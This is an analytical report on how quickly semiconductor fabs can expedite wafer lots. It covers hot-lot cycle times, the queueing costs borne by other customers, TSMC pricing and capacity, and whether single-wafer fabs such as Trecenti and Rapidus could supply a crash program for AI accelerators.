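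The formula also omits breakdowns. Each tool in SMT2020 fails about once a week on average. Breakdowns and planned maintenance together leave lithography machines available 86% of the time and ion implanters 80%. A hot lot can usually go to another tool in the group, but if it has to return to one particular lithography machine, there is about a 14% chance that the machine is out of service. A fab can lower that chance by postponing planned maintenance for an important lot, but the risk of a breakdown remains.

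### What priority cannot remove

Processing takes as long for a hot lot as for any other. A furnace has to heat and cool slowly, and some deposition methods build a film almost one layer of atoms at a time. The lot also has to travel between steps, and although priority can shorten its wait for a vehicle, it doesn't shorten the trip. If each of the roughly 600 steps in SMT2020's longest route requires a trip of 5 to 10 minutes, the trips add up to about three days.

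Measurements also take time. In SMT2020, about half of the measurement steps after lithography apply to every lot, and the others apply to between 10% and 50% of lots. A fab could skip the optional ones for a hot lot. But engineers have the most reason to measure the first lot of a new chip, and a missed error could waste weeks of further processing.

Hassoun and colleagues also allow for reprinting a layer at about a third of lithography steps, with 0.5% to 2% of lots needing it at each of those steps. At those rates, a process with 81 layers would have 27 such steps, and a lot would have a 13% to 42% chance of at least one repeat. Each repeat delays a hot lot by hours rather than weeks, because the fab can strip off the light-sensitive film and start the layer over.

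Tool failures can be much worse. The fab can usually strip and recoat the wafers if a tool fails during lithography. If a tool fails during etching, the wafers inside are lost, and those already finished go on as a smaller lot. A program that needs only a few wafers can survive this as long as the tool doesn't ruin all of them.

Wafers can also wait only a limited time between certain steps, because exposed surfaces oxidize or pick up contamination. Kopp and colleagues' model has up to 42 such time-limited stretches in a single product's route, and a lot that exceeds a limit will probably be scrap. Giving a lot priority usually helps it meet the limits, but not if the next tool is down. The cautious policy is to hold a lot at the start of a stretch until every tool it needs there is available. A few hours' delay is worth accepting for a first lot that would take weeks to replace.

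### What smaller lots gain

FabTime's *Cycle Time Management Newsletter* (2005) points out that the raw process time for a given chip depends on lot size.

In Leachman's lithography example, exposure accounts for 25 of the lot's 45 minutes. If the other 20 minutes go to loading, coating, baking and developing, and don't depend on the number of wafers, a lot of five would take 25 minutes and a single wafer 21. Most of the gain comes from cutting the lot to five. At a polishing tool that handles 60 to 80 wafers an hour, a rate given in jms_embedded's thread, 25 wafers take about 19 to 25 minutes and five take 4 or 5.

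A furnace step or a trip along the ceiling rails takes as long for five wafers as for 25. The time saved by running a smaller lot therefore depends on how much of the process handles wafers one at a time, which foundries don't disclose. For illustration, if a 25-wafer lot had a raw process time of 30 days, half of it proportional to the number of wafers, a five-wafer lot would need 15 + 3 = 18 days.

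Five wafers have the area for 420 dies the size of Jalapeño's, which could be plenty for samples even after losses. But one bad etch could destroy most of the lot. Small lots make little sense for volume production because they multiply the containers that the fab has to move and load.

### Simulated and reported cycle times

SMT2020 gives the most detailed public results for hot lots in a large, busy fab. Tassel and colleagues simulated six months of production 100 times. The table shows their averages under a standard dispatching rule for the product with the longest route, which has 44 mask layers. In this fab, about one lot in 40 is hot.

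| Lot | Days in fab | X-factor | Days per mask layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| With no waiting | 24.8 | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| Super hot | 33.9 | 1.4 | 0.77 |
| Hot | 34.0 | 1.4 | 0.77 |
| Regular | 90.8 | 3.7 | 2.06 |

A regular lot waits 66 days and a hot lot about nine, so priority cuts waiting by 86% and total time by 63%. FabTime says the time with no waiting usually excludes transport. If it does here, about three of the hot lot's nine days are travel, and busy or broken tools would account for the rest.

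In the simulation, super hot lots are hardly any faster than hot lots. Hot lots are so rare that they seldom wait for the same tool, so ranking one above another makes little difference. The dispatcher chooses only among lots already waiting, so it can't hold a tool for one that is about to arrive. A simulated super hot lot therefore just goes to the front of the line, as a hot lot does, and the results don't show how fast a hand-carry lot would be.

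Better scheduling doesn't speed up hot lots much either. Tassel and colleagues trained a neural network to choose the order of lots, and it cut the time for regular lots from 90.8 days to 63.7, but for hot lots only from 34.0 days to 33.6. Hot lots' cycle time also depends little on the state of the fab. In a second simulated fab with ten products instead of two, regular lots of the same product took 74.4 days under the standard rule, but hot lots took 33.7.

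X-factors from different studies should be compared with care, because they depend on how each study measures raw process time. Hassoun and colleagues measured it by sending lots through an almost empty simulated fab, with transport and some maintenance delays included, and got 28.7 days for this product. Using that figure, a hot lot that takes 34 days has an X-factor of 1.2 rather than 1.4.

There is much less evidence from real fabs. The best-known case is from 2002, when Mike Hillis and Jennifer Robinson described the first lot of a critical new product in a large fab with a 0.18-micron process, many generations behind today's. According to FabTime, the lot was 14 days behind schedule when the fab began to treat it as a hand-carry lot, and it shipped early. The fab set a maximum time for the lot to wait at any step, limited the number of such lots, and used FabTime's software to alert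 staff when the lot was stuck. It also made sure that production managers understood why the lot mattered, because super-expedited lots cause resentment. Robinson edits FabTime's newsletter, and the company had a reason to publicize a case that involved its software. The lot could presumably recover because its schedule had allowed for some waiting. Days per layer can't be calculated without the lot's total cycle time.

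For 7nm and below, the public evidence is mostly remarks by people in the industry. The customer who bought TSMC's top priority for a 5nm chip wrote in jms_embedded's thread that such a lot took "two months or so". Taking that as 60 days, and using Patel and Ahmad's count of 81 masks, gives 0.74 days per layer. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, estimated about 75 masks from a TSMC paper and relayed another estimate of about 70. Those counts give 0.80 to 0.86 days per layer.

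The same customer said the service cut ten days from the time needed to make the chip, but did not say what it was being compared with. The comparison may have been with a cheaper level of priority, and some of the saving may have come from faster mask-making. A contributor to jms_embedded's *Primary contributors to wafer fab cycle time* had seen data in which hot lots saved at least 30 days on recent processes with cycle times of more than 100 days. That would leave around 70 days, a much smaller improvement than in the simulation. Restrictions on which tools a lot may use could explain part of the difference, but these remarks are too imprecise to confirm that.

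### An estimate for a leading-edge lot

An expedited lot's cycle time is its raw process time multiplied by the X-factor it can achieve with priority. If a full lot on a 120-day process has a raw process time of 24 to 48 days, as estimated earlier, and achieves the simulated hot lot's X-factor of 1.4, it would take 34 to 67 days.

A reasonable estimate for an expedited lot of 25 wafers is therefore 35 to 65 days in the fab, or roughly five to nine weeks. For a process with 81 masks, that is about 0.4 to 0.8 days per layer. The estimate is based on uncertain inputs, and no foundry has promised these times.

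The evidence better supports the upper half of the range. The top-priority 5nm lot took about 60 days, and SMT2020's rate of 0.77 days per layer would give 63 days for 81 layers. The lower half would require a short raw process time, and probably reserved tools or a smaller lot. At the same number of days per layer, a process with 100 layers would take nearly a quarter longer, or about 43 to 80 days. These figures all assume the lot survives. If a tool ruins it in the sixth week and no second lot is following, production must restart from bare wafers.

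## How many wafers can be expedited, and at what cost

A hot lot might get through a leading-edge fab in five to nine weeks, but only because most other lots aren't hot. Priority changes the order in which a tool processes lots but adds no tool time, so if every lot were hot, they would all wait as long as before. The number of wafers a program can expedite therefore depends on how much the foundry, or a government, is willing to delay other customers' wafers.

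### What a hot lot costs the lots behind it

INFICON's *New Metric*, published by the company that sells FabTime's software, gives an example in which four lots go through one tool that takes two hours per lot. If the tool processes them in order of arrival, the lots spend a total of 18 hours there, including waiting. The fourth lot arrives just as the first one finishes, with two others in line, so it waits four hours. If the fourth lot is hot, it starts at once and the other two each wait two hours longer, so the total is still 18 hours.

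A hot lot delays more lots when the queue is longer. INFICON also charts a case in which two hot lots reached a group of lithography tools within an hour, when about 25 lots were waiting. One hot lot took 0.8 hours and the other 0.5, so each waiting lot started about 1.3 hours later. Together, the waiting lots lost more than 32 hours at this one step. A hot lot jumps the queue at hundreds of steps.

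The one-tool model used earlier for hot lots also gives the average effect on regular lots. Without priorities, a lot waits W0/(1 − U), where W0 is the average wait for the job in progress and U is the tool's utilization. With priorities, more hot lots arrive while a regular lot is waiting, and they take a share Uh of the tool's time. Only 1 − Uh is left for working through the rest of the queue, so the regular lot's wait, Wr, becomes:

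Wr = [W0/(1 − U)] × [1/(1 − Uh)]

FabTime (2018) calls the last term the hot lot multiplier. Uh is the overall utilization times the share of lots that are hot. With 85% utilization and 10% hot lots, Uh is 0.085 and the multiplier is 1/0.915 = 1.09. The table gives the results for other shares, along with the model's X-factors.

| Share of lots that are hot | Multiplier for regular lots' waiting | X-factor of a hot lot | X-factor of a regular lot |
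|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | – | 6.7 |
| 5% | 1.04 | 1.9 | 6.9 |
| 10% | 1.09 | 1.9 | 7.2 |
| 25% | 1.27 | 2.1 | 8.2 |
| 50% | 1.74 | 2.5 | 10.9 |

FabTime describes a multiplier of 1.09 as a 9% increase in cycle time, but the multiplier in its formula applies only to waiting time. Suppose a regular lot takes 120 days, 90 of them waiting, and every tool is 85% busy. With 10% hot lots, the wait grows to 98 days and the cycle time to 128, an increase of 7%. With 25%, the cycle time grows to 144 days, an increase of 20%.

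FabTime points out that these figures are lower bounds, because the formula assumes that hot lots only shift waiting from some lots to others. Real hot lots also waste some capacity, since they may force an extra set-up or make a furnace run half empty. If this raised a tool's utilization from 85% to 87%, the average wait in an ordinary queue would rise by 18%, from 5.7 processing times to 6.7. That is twice the effect of the multiplier at 10% hot lots.

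Hot lots also make the cycle time of regular lots less predictable. Ehteshami, Petrakian and Shabe (1992), in *Trade-offs in cycle time management*, simulated a fab with growing proportions of hot lots and found that the average and standard deviation of the other lots' cycle time rose "dramatically". They argued that a fab with many hot lots has to either deliver more of its regular orders late or pay for larger inventories. A customer can plan around a delay that is always eight days, but has to keep spare stock if the delay is uncertain.

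### When priority reduces output

Holding tools idle for a lot can cost the fab finished wafers as well as time. DeJong and Wu (2002), in *Simulating the Transport and Scheduling of Priority Lots in Semiconductor Factories*, measured this with a detailed simulation at Intel. Their model has three priority classes:

- Priority 1 lots reserve tools ahead of their arrival. They also run without waiting for a full batch or for the usual minimum number of lots in a cascade.
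- Priority 2 lots can break up batches and cascades in the same way, but they can't reserve tools.
- Priority 3 lots go into the next batch or cascade.

All other lots run in order of arrival. Priority 1 corresponds to a hand-carry lot, and Priority 3 to an ordinary front-of-the-line lot.

DeJong and Wu started with a fab close to its capacity limit and no priority lots, then added Priority 1 lots one at a time. The fab reserved tools for each of these lots three hours in advance. Even one Priority 1 lot slowed the regular lots, and the slowdown appeared to grow exponentially with each one added. Weekly output stayed about the same with up to three Priority 1 lots, then fell to 96% of the baseline with four and 92% with five. Output fell because tools stood idle and some batches ran below the usual minimum size.

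If the fab normally finishes 10,000 wafers a month, an 8% loss is 800 wafers a month. The five lots that cause it contain 125 wafers in total. If they take two months to finish, the fab loses 1,600 wafers of output to speed up 125.

Giving lots priority for transport disrupted other production much less. When DeJong and Wu let priority lots claim vehicles and loading ports first, those lots moved faster, regular lots kept about the same speed, and total output showed no statistically significant change. Most of the benefit came from faster delivery within a bay (a group of neighboring tools), because a lot competes for more equipment there than on the rails between bays.

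The threshold of three lots applies to one simulated fab from 2002, and DeJong and Wu don't give its size. A modern gigafab has more tools of each kind, so holding one idle takes up a smaller share of its capacity, and it could probably handle more such lots. But the result fits FabTime's advice to run no more than one or two hand-carry lots at a time. That limit also helps because staff who see emergency lots too often stop treating them as emergencies.

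FabTime recommends limiting front-of-the-line lots to 5% to 10% of all unfinished lots, and has observed that 5% is a common target. INFICON warns that the share tends to creep up because each additional hot lot causes only a small delay.

If a fab limits hot lots to a certain share of its unfinished lots, they can make up a larger share of new starts, because they leave the fab sooner. In SMT2020, the simulated fab described earlier, a hot lot takes 34 days and a regular lot about 91, so if 10% of the lots started are hot, hot lots make up only 4% of those in the fab at any time. A limit of 10% of unfinished lots would allow about 23% of starts to be hot. FabTime doesn't distinguish between the share of starts and the share of unfinished lots, and it uses the same percentages in its formula, which should strictly use the share of work rather than of unfinished lots.

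### Who bears the delay

Whether a large share of hot lots is worthwhile depends on whose costs are counted. *Putting a Price Tag on Hot Lots and Expediting in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Neuner, Haeussler and colleagues, 2022) simulated a scaled-down fab with 12 machines and three products. In the simulation, 20% or 40% of orders were urgent, with due dates about half as far away as those of regular orders. The paper compared running all orders in order of arrival with running the urgent ones first. Late orders, unfinished lots and finished stock all cost money in the model. The table shows the costs, in the model's own units, before and after urgent orders got priority.

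| Bottleneck utilization | Urgent orders | Cost of late urgent orders | Cost of late regular orders | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 7,360 → 426 | 871 → 3,626 | 134,577 → 128,822 |
| 90% | 40% | 14,706 → 1,082 | 652 → 9,540 | 136,604 → 129,856 |
| 95% | 20% | 15,229 → 875 | 7,792 → 17,427 | 172,501 → 166,360 |
| 95% | 40% | 30,399 → 2,248 | 5,838 → 32,486 | 182,049 → 179,885 |

Priority reduced the total cost in the first three cases. In the last, the change was not statistically significant, and Neuner and colleagues recommend against expediting in a fab this full with this many urgent orders. The cost of late urgent orders still fell by 93% in that case, but higher lateness costs for regular orders offset almost all of the saving.

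The usual limit of 5% to 10% hot lots is more commercial than physical, so a crash program focused mainly on its own wafers could exceed it. In the one-tool model, hot lots have an X-factor of 2.5 even when half of all lots are hot, while the other lots have an X-factor of 10.9. FabTime makes an exception to the limit for fabs with two truly separate classes of work, such as chips made to order and chips made for stock. Such a fab might always run the first class ahead of the second and accept long cycle times for the second. A government could treat verification chips this way if it were willing to let other chips arrive months late.

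Neuner and colleagues also calculated how much extra profit an urgent order must bring in to cover the costs it causes when the fab accepts it but gives it no priority. This was about 20% of the cost of one lot being one day late at 90% utilization, and about 93% at 95% utilization. Urgent orders are therefore much more expensive to accommodate in nearly full fabs, such as those that make AI accelerators.

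### What foundries charge

TSMC does not publish what it charges for priority, so the available figures are second-hand. In July 2024, DIGITIMES reported, citing industry sources, that Chinese customers were willing to pay TSMC 40% extra for super hot runs, which resemble hand-carry service. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Received Urgent Orders from Chinese Clients* (2024) relayed that the buyers might include Bitmain, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and Sanechips, which were stockpiling chips as US-China tensions grew.

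Later estimates are higher. In *TSMC’s 3nm Capacity Will Almost Reach Its Limit By 2026*, Sohail cites a JPMorgan supply-chain survey which found that some customers had offered 50% to 100% above the regular price for hot runs on the 3nm process. These orders accounted for only about 10% of capacity. Zuhair reports premiums of up to 100% in *TSMC’s Chip Demand Is So Gigantic That Customers Are Willing to Pay*, but that figure also comes from a JPMorgan analyst, so it is not independent confirmation.

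TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Plans Up to 10% Price Hikes in 2027* (2026), citing the newspaper Nikkei, reports that TSMC will raise base prices by 5% to 10% in 2027. On orders for high-performance computing chips, the category that includes AI accelerators, it will add 10% to 15% for wafers beyond the customer's original commitment. A program with no prior commitment might have to pay this surcharge on all its wafers, even those that run at ordinary speed. TSMC declined to confirm the report, saying it does not comment on pricing, according to TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Declines To Confirm Report of 2027 Price Hikes*.

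### Booking capacity

A customer needs a place in the production schedule before its wafers can enter the fab, and the wait for one is sometimes longer than the wafers' wait in the queue inside. According to Culpium, TSMC asks customers to pay for their quarterly allotments about six months before manufacturing starts. Fabrication and packaging take another four to six months, so a chip company has to decide on its order up to a year before delivery.

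Very few production slots are open. In early 2026, TechInsights' *Industry Performance (TCI Graphics)* (2026) described TSMC's 3nm capacity as fully booked through 2026 and 2027. In October 2026, TSMC said it expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026 (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*).

Culpium describes hot runs as last-minute requests that are exceptions to this timetable. If so, a hot-run premium may pay for both a wafer start that the customer had not booked and faster movement through the fab. A customer that already has an allocation needs only the faster movement. A crash program with no allocation could save more time by skipping the six-month booking period than by jumping every queue in the fab.

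TSMC doesn't guarantee hot runs, probably because each hot lot delays the wafers of other customers, who have already paid for nearly every place in the schedule. Hot lots also delay one another, so a foundry that sold priority to everyone who asked would soon be unable to deliver the speed it had promised.

Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that TSMC was adjusting customers' allocations in September 2026 as their orders changed, and that Annapurna, Amazon's chip unit, had received more 3nm capacity. But total capacity grows slowly compared with the needs of a crash program. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) explain in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that TSMC has run out of cleanroom space and must build more before it can install more tools. They expected the 3nm lines to run at over 100% of planned capacity in the second half of 2026, and concluded that for the next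 two years a customer could get more wafers only if another gave some up.

TSMC is getting some extra 3nm output from existing buildings, and told investors in July 2026 that it was converting 5nm tools to 3nm work. According to Fudzilla, JPMorgan analysts estimated that converting part of one site's 4nm production would add around 25,000 wafers a month, and that running some later 3nm steps on idle lines for older processes would add 5,000 to 10,000. New buildings take longer. TSMC's second fab in Arizona should start production in the third quarter of 2027, and an additional 3nm fab in Tainan in the first half of 2028, as 张 reports.

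### From wafers to accelerators

The number of accelerators per wafer determines how much of this capacity a program needs. If a wafer holds 60 large dies, 60% of them work, and each accelerator uses two, then a wafer provides 60 × 0.6 / 2 = 18 accelerators. A lot of 25 wafers provides 450.

Hand-carry service can supply samples but not a data center. If a fab runs two hand-carried lots at a time and each takes two months, it finishes 12 lots a year, enough for 5,400 accelerators.

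One million accelerators would take about 55,600 wafers, or 2,200 lots. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes Up to 15% 3nm Price Hike in 2H26* (2026) relays that TSMC's 3nm capacity rose from around 130,000 wafers a month in early 2026 to between 160,000 and 175,000 in the second quarter. If a tenth of that capacity can run as hot lots, as JPMorgan estimates, and the program gets all of it, the program can start 16,000 to 17,500 wafers a month and would take 3.2 to 3.5 months to start all 55,600. KGI's *2Q26 財報與法說預覽* (2026) estimates a lower capacity of 150,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, at which starting them would take 3.7 months.

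The assumption of 18 accelerators per wafer matters more than the capacity figure, and it may be optimistic. Chiam and colleagues calculated that if TSMC moved a quarter of the year's 437,000 3nm smartphone wafers to AI, those 109,000 wafers would provide about 0.7 million of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7 accelerators. That is about 6 Rubin GPUs or 14 TPUs per wafer. The table applies those ratios to the same order of one million accelerators.

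| Basis | Accelerators per wafer | Wafers for one million | Months of starts at a tenth of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions above | 18 | 55,600 | 3.2–3.5 |
| TPU v7 | 14 | 73,000 | 4.2–4.6 |
| Rubin | 6 | 156,000 | 8.9–9.8 |

A program with a design as demanding as Rubin would need nearly three times as many wafers as the simple calculation gives. A smaller accelerator would shorten the schedule for volume more than any priority the program could buy, but data centers would need more accelerators for the same computing power.

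Thousands of hot lots of one product would also delay each other, because they all need the same masks. If each exposure takes a minute, 16,000 to 17,500 wafers a month would keep every mask in use for nine to ten hours a day. One mask set could handle that volume, but lots would sometimes wait for a mask even when a lithography machine was free. A second set would reduce those waits.

The premium would be affordable. TSMC's 3nm revenue was $25 billion in 2025, according to Culpium. Dividing by 130,000 wafers a month gives about $16,000 a wafer, though the true average was probably higher because capacity was still growing. At an assumed $20,000 a wafer, a 100% premium would add about $1,100 to the cost of each accelerator, or $1.1 billion for a million. A leading accelerator sells for tens of thousands of dollars, so a crash program would run out of capacity to buy long before the premium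 became its main expense.

### Taking other customers' places

A government with legal powers to reorder production could give the program more than the tenth of capacity sold as hot runs. If it gave the program half of all 3nm wafer starts, at ordinary priority, the program could start its 55,600 wafers in about three weeks instead of more than three months.

The program's wafers would still enter a full fab and join the same queues as the hundreds of thousands of other customers' wafers already inside. Replacing one customer's starts with another's does not change the number of wafers in the fab, so by Little's law the average cycle time does not change either. The queues would shrink only if the fab left some of the freed starts unused.

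At ordinary speed, each wafer takes three to five months, so the last would be finished three and a half to six months after the first one started. If the wafers ran as hot lots on a tenth of capacity, taking 35 to 65 days each, the last would be finished in about four and a half to five and a half months. The two methods take about equally long for the whole million, but the first hot-lot wafers come out after five to nine weeks, so packaging and testing can begin much sooner.

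Combining the two would be faster still. If the program had half of all starts and each of its lots took 35 to 65 days, it could finish all the wafers in two to three months. But with so many hot lots in the fab, they would queue behind each other and probably exceed those times. The program would also need at least two or three copies of each mask, since one copy can't make that many exposures in a day.

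Wafers alone would not be enough, because each accelerator also needs memory and packaging capacity. Expedited orders would also increasingly displace other AI chips. Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would take just under 60% of 3nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. A program that took half of all starts in 2027 would therefore have to displace AI chips even if it first took every wafer meant for phones and personal computers.

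## Fabs built for short cycle times

A hot lot moves quickly because other lots wait for it, so a fab can't make most of its lots hot. A fab can instead be built to move every lot quickly. Such a fab needs spare capacity to keep queues short, and it uses single-wafer tools in place of batch tools, which process many wafers together.

### Waiting for a full furnace and a full lot

Many batch tools process up to eight lots at once, and a run takes the same time however many lots it holds, according to INFICON's *10 Recommendations for Fab Cycle Time Improvement*. A half-empty run wastes half the tool's capacity, so fabs have a reason to wait for a full load. Brandl, Roßbach and Terbrack report that up to a third of a fab's operations run on batch tools.

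Furnaces are the slowest of these. *トレセンティテクノロジーズによる新半導体生産システムの開発* (Kitazawa, Inoue and Aoshima, 2005), a case study of the Japanese fab Trecenti, reports that a furnace run of 100 wafers takes about five hours. The furnace starts at around 400°C, heats slowly to about 1,000°C, and then takes one or two hours to cool. Trecenti's single-wafer tool heated each wafer with about 400 halogen lamps, cooled it with nitrogen, and finished it in about two minutes.

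Suppose a lot of 25 wafers arrives every 90 minutes at a furnace that holds four lots. The first lot waits four and a half hours for the other three, and the average wait is 2.25 hours. The run takes five hours. All four lots then reach the next tool together, and if that tool needs 50 minutes per lot, they wait another 1.25 hours on average. The average lot takes 8.5 hours from reaching the furnace to starting the next step. A single-wafer tool at two minutes per wafer would process the lot in 50 minutes, with no wait before or after.

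Even with single-wafer tools, each wafer has to wait for the other 24 in its lot. The table shows how long wafers take to pass through three such tools in a row at two minutes per wafer, excluding transport.

| Wafers per lot | Minutes for one lot to pass three tools | Minutes until 25 wafers have passed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 150 | 150 |
| 13 (the second lot has 12) | 78 | 102 |
| 5 | 30 | 70 |
| 1 | 6 | 54 |

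Smaller lots shorten cycle time because the second tool can start on the first wafers while the first tool is still working on the rest. They help less in a fab with furnaces, where small lots still have to wait for a full load.

### Koike's simulation and the Trecenti fab

Atsuyoshi Koike, who now heads the foundry Rapidus, proposed a fab with only single-wafer tools in *A new fab concept in the 300 mm wafer era* (2000). *The Future of Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ishimaru, 2024), a set of Rapidus slides, reproduces the results of Koike's simulation. The baseline fab had both batch and single-wafer tools and ran 25 wafers per lot. Replacing all the batch tools with single-wafer tools cut cycle time by 40% and narrowed its spread by 15%. Also reducing the lot size to 13 wafers brought the total reductions from the baseline to 60% and 30%.

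An independent simulation found smaller savings. *Simulation Analysis of Semiconductor Manufacturing with Small Lot Size* (2008), by Schmidt and Rose of the chipmaker AMD and Dresden University of Technology, modeled a fab with 24-wafer lots. Single-wafer tools cut its cycle time by 24%. Halving the lots to 12 wafers cut the remaining time by another 24%, for a total reduction of about 42%. Even smaller lots brought diminishing returns. The baseline fab was already very fast, with an X-factor of 1.75, so it had less waiting to remove than most. It also made only one product. Single-wafer tools would save more in a fab with several products, where lots wait longer for others that need the same furnace run.

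Koike tried the idea at Trecenti, which Hitachi and the Taiwanese foundry UMC set up in 2000. Trecenti was the first factory to mass-produce chips on 30-centimeter wafers, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Transition to 300-mm wafers* (2019). Its vehicles ran on rails at more than 2.5 meters per second, and its control system let urgent lots overtake others. Kitazawa and colleagues report that delivery times fell from 60 days to 30 for ordinary orders and from 30 days to 7 for express orders.

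According to Semiconductor Digest's *Is total single wafer the fundamental change the industry needs?*, Trecenti's ordinary lots took one day per mask layer. That is about as fast as a good conventional fab, but Trecenti's express lots were much faster. The record was 5.8 days for a 25-layer chip, or 0.23 days per layer. *Single-Wafer Technology in a 300-mm Wafer Fab*, by Trecenti engineers Ikeda, Nemoto and Funabashi, reports a similar figure of 0.25. By comparison, a top-priority 5nm lot at TSMC took roughly 0.74 days per layer.

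Single-wafer tools may not fully explain Trecenti's short cycle times. The fab opened just before the chip slump of 2001 and had spare capacity, which shortens queues in any fab. Its chips were also much simpler than today's. The slump also hurt the business. UMC left in 2002, and the chipmaker Renesas absorbed Trecenti in 2005. The fab kept producing chips but was no longer an independent foundry.

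### Rapidus's promise of 15 days

Rapidus, founded in 2022 with heavy support from the Japanese government, is trying the idea again on a 2nm process. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2025, the company said its cycle time would be 50 days, compared with a typical 120, and 15 days for hot lots (van Gerven, 2025, *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*).

The 50-day figure looks like a projection from Koike's simulation, since cutting 120 days by 60% gives 48. Rapidus had no volume production in 2025, so it can't have measured how long ordinary lots take in a full fab. Schmidt and Rose's total saving of 42% would give 70 days instead. At Trecenti's usual pace of one day per layer, a process with 80 to 100 layers would take 80 to 100 days.

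Fifteen days is well below the raw process time of a 25-wafer lot, estimated earlier at 24 to 40 days with no waiting. A conventional fab with full lots could not achieve it, however high the lot's priority. Single-wafer tools and small lots could make it possible because they reduce the raw process time itself.

With 1,000 steps, a 15-day cycle leaves 21.6 minutes for each step. If transport takes five of those minutes, a 25-wafer lot can spend only 40 seconds per wafer at each tool, less than the one minute a lithography exposure may take. A five-wafer lot can spend 3.3 minutes per wafer. Even with 600 steps, the 25-wafer lot gets only 74 seconds per wafer. It would therefore be very hard to finish a 25-wafer lot in 15 days, but a lot of about five wafers might finish in that time if it hardly ever waited.

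Trecenti's record is mixed evidence that Rapidus can reach a 15-day cycle. At Trecenti's record pace of 0.23 days per layer, 80 to 100 layers would take 19 to 23 days, so Rapidus would have to be faster per layer than Trecenti ever was. But Kitazawa and colleagues put a typical process of that period at 500 to 600 steps. If the record chip had that many, it averaged 14 to 17 minutes per step, which is faster than Rapidus needs. Fifteen days is best treated as a target for a few wafers under ideal conditions.

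### What the first transistors showed

The first lot entered Rapidus's pilot line on June 16, 2025, and the company had measurements from working transistors on July 10, according to Converge Digest's *Hot Chips 2025* (2025). The article gives the interval as 12 days, but its dates are 24 days apart.

Rapidus (2025) announced that it had connected more than 200 tools and had begun to get electrical measurements from its prototype wafers. This showed that the tools could work together well enough to build 2nm transistors, an achievement for a new company because these transistors are difficult to make.

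Rapidus's 24-day prototype run didn't show that a finished chip takes 24 days. Engineers can test individual transistors before the fab has added most of the wiring above them, and Koike did not disclose how many functional chips the wafers held, according to Bloomberg's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus' First Chip Prototype* (2025). The line was also nearly empty, so the lot had few others to wait for. But engineers probably stopped the lot often for measurements, so a later run could be faster.

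The next step, making working SRAM, has been harder. SRAM is a fast memory built from the same transistors as a processor's logic. Every processor contains it, and AI accelerators contain a lot. In November 2026, 16 months after the transistor results, Shilov (2026) reported in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* that the company still had trouble making working memory cells. A fast fab can repeat a failed experiment sooner, but its engineers still have to find out why it failed.

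### Where Rapidus stands in late 2026

Rapidus is still in test production. EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* reports that on November 11, 2026, the company said it still planned to start mass production between October 2027 and March 2028, the second half of its fiscal 2027. Three weeks later, Rapidus limited that plan to its simpler chips. High-performance AI chips will follow in April 2028 at the earliest.

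The delay comes from the process design kit, the package of data engineers need to design a chip for a particular process. Early customers apparently received a version in early 2026. Rapidus now plans two kits, according to Faisal's *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (2026). The standard kit for uses such as cars and robots could arrive at the start of 2027, and the one for data-center chips around 2028. A spokesperson explained that potential customers keep asking for more demanding specifications as AI advances, according to 凤凰网科技's *日本“全村希望” Rapidus宣布推迟尖端芯片生产* (2026).

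As of July 2026, Rapidus had talked to more than 60 companies and given about ten of them preliminary prices, but none had committed to a volume order, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*. Rapidus had not published its yield, the share of dies that work, though Faisal relays reports from November that yields were improving slowly.

The company's lack of customers could help an urgent program, which would have few other orders to displace. The Japanese government is also the largest shareholder and can veto major decisions. But the company has only one fab, so it could not move production to another site if something stopped that one.

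### What the speed costs

Single-wafer versions of most batch tools already exist. Schmidt and Rose explain that fabs don't use them because they cost more to own and run for the same output. A conventional bath cleans about 100 wafers in 70 minutes, or 86 an hour. A single-wafer cleaner that took two minutes per wafer would clean 30 an hour, so the fab would need three to replace one bath. Trecenti had to develop new cleaning chemistry to reduce this disadvantage. Single-wafer tools compare better in heat treatment, where the lamp-heated tool could process 30 wafers an hour and the batch furnace, which takes five hours per run, only 20.

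Small lots raise costs. Lots of 13 wafers roughly double the number of containers to move, and tools that need a new set-up for each product may have to change over more often. Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* adds that single-wafer equipment is more complex and that coordinating wafer movement takes extra work.

A crash program would have to build a new fab rather than convert an old one. When Trecenti replaced a 10-to-20-minute heat treatment with a 20-second one, its engineers also had to adjust the films involved. A conventional foundry would have to make and test such changes at hundreds of steps while still producing chips for its customers.

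Capacity is a further limit. Rapidus plans to start with about 6,000 wafers a month and reach 25,000 within a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus targets mass 2nm chip production in 2027, quadruples capacity ramp up*. By the earlier estimates, a million accelerators would take 55,600 to 156,000 wafers, depending on the design. Starting that many would take 9 to 26 months at the initial rate and about two to six months at the full rate. These figures assume that the program gets the whole fab and that yields are like those of an established process. A tenth of TSMC's 3nm capacity might run as hot lots, and Rapidus's full rate is about one and a half times that amount, but Rapidus is unlikely to reach it before late 2028.

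### Moving a design to a fast fab

A program with a finished design for TSMC can't simply send it to Rapidus. A foundry's design kit contains rules for the width and spacing of the lines on a chip, models of how the transistors behave, and usually a library of small ready-made circuits called standard cells, all of which depend on that foundry's process. The code that describes what the chip does can stay largely the same, but engineers have to lay out the circuits again with the new cells. They also have to replace the memory blocks and the circuits that communicate with other chips, then check the timing and power of the whole design. The new layout needs its own masks.

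If a program already has a TSMC design, this work would probably take longer than the faster fab saves. If a top-priority lot takes 60 days at TSMC and 15 at Rapidus, the move saves 45 days per trip through the fab. OpenAI needed nine months to take its Jalapeño accelerator from initial design to tape-out, and redoing even a quarter of that work would take more than two months. Ishimaru says Rapidus aims to cut design time by more than half with AI tools, but the company has yet to demonstrate this on a customer's accelerator.

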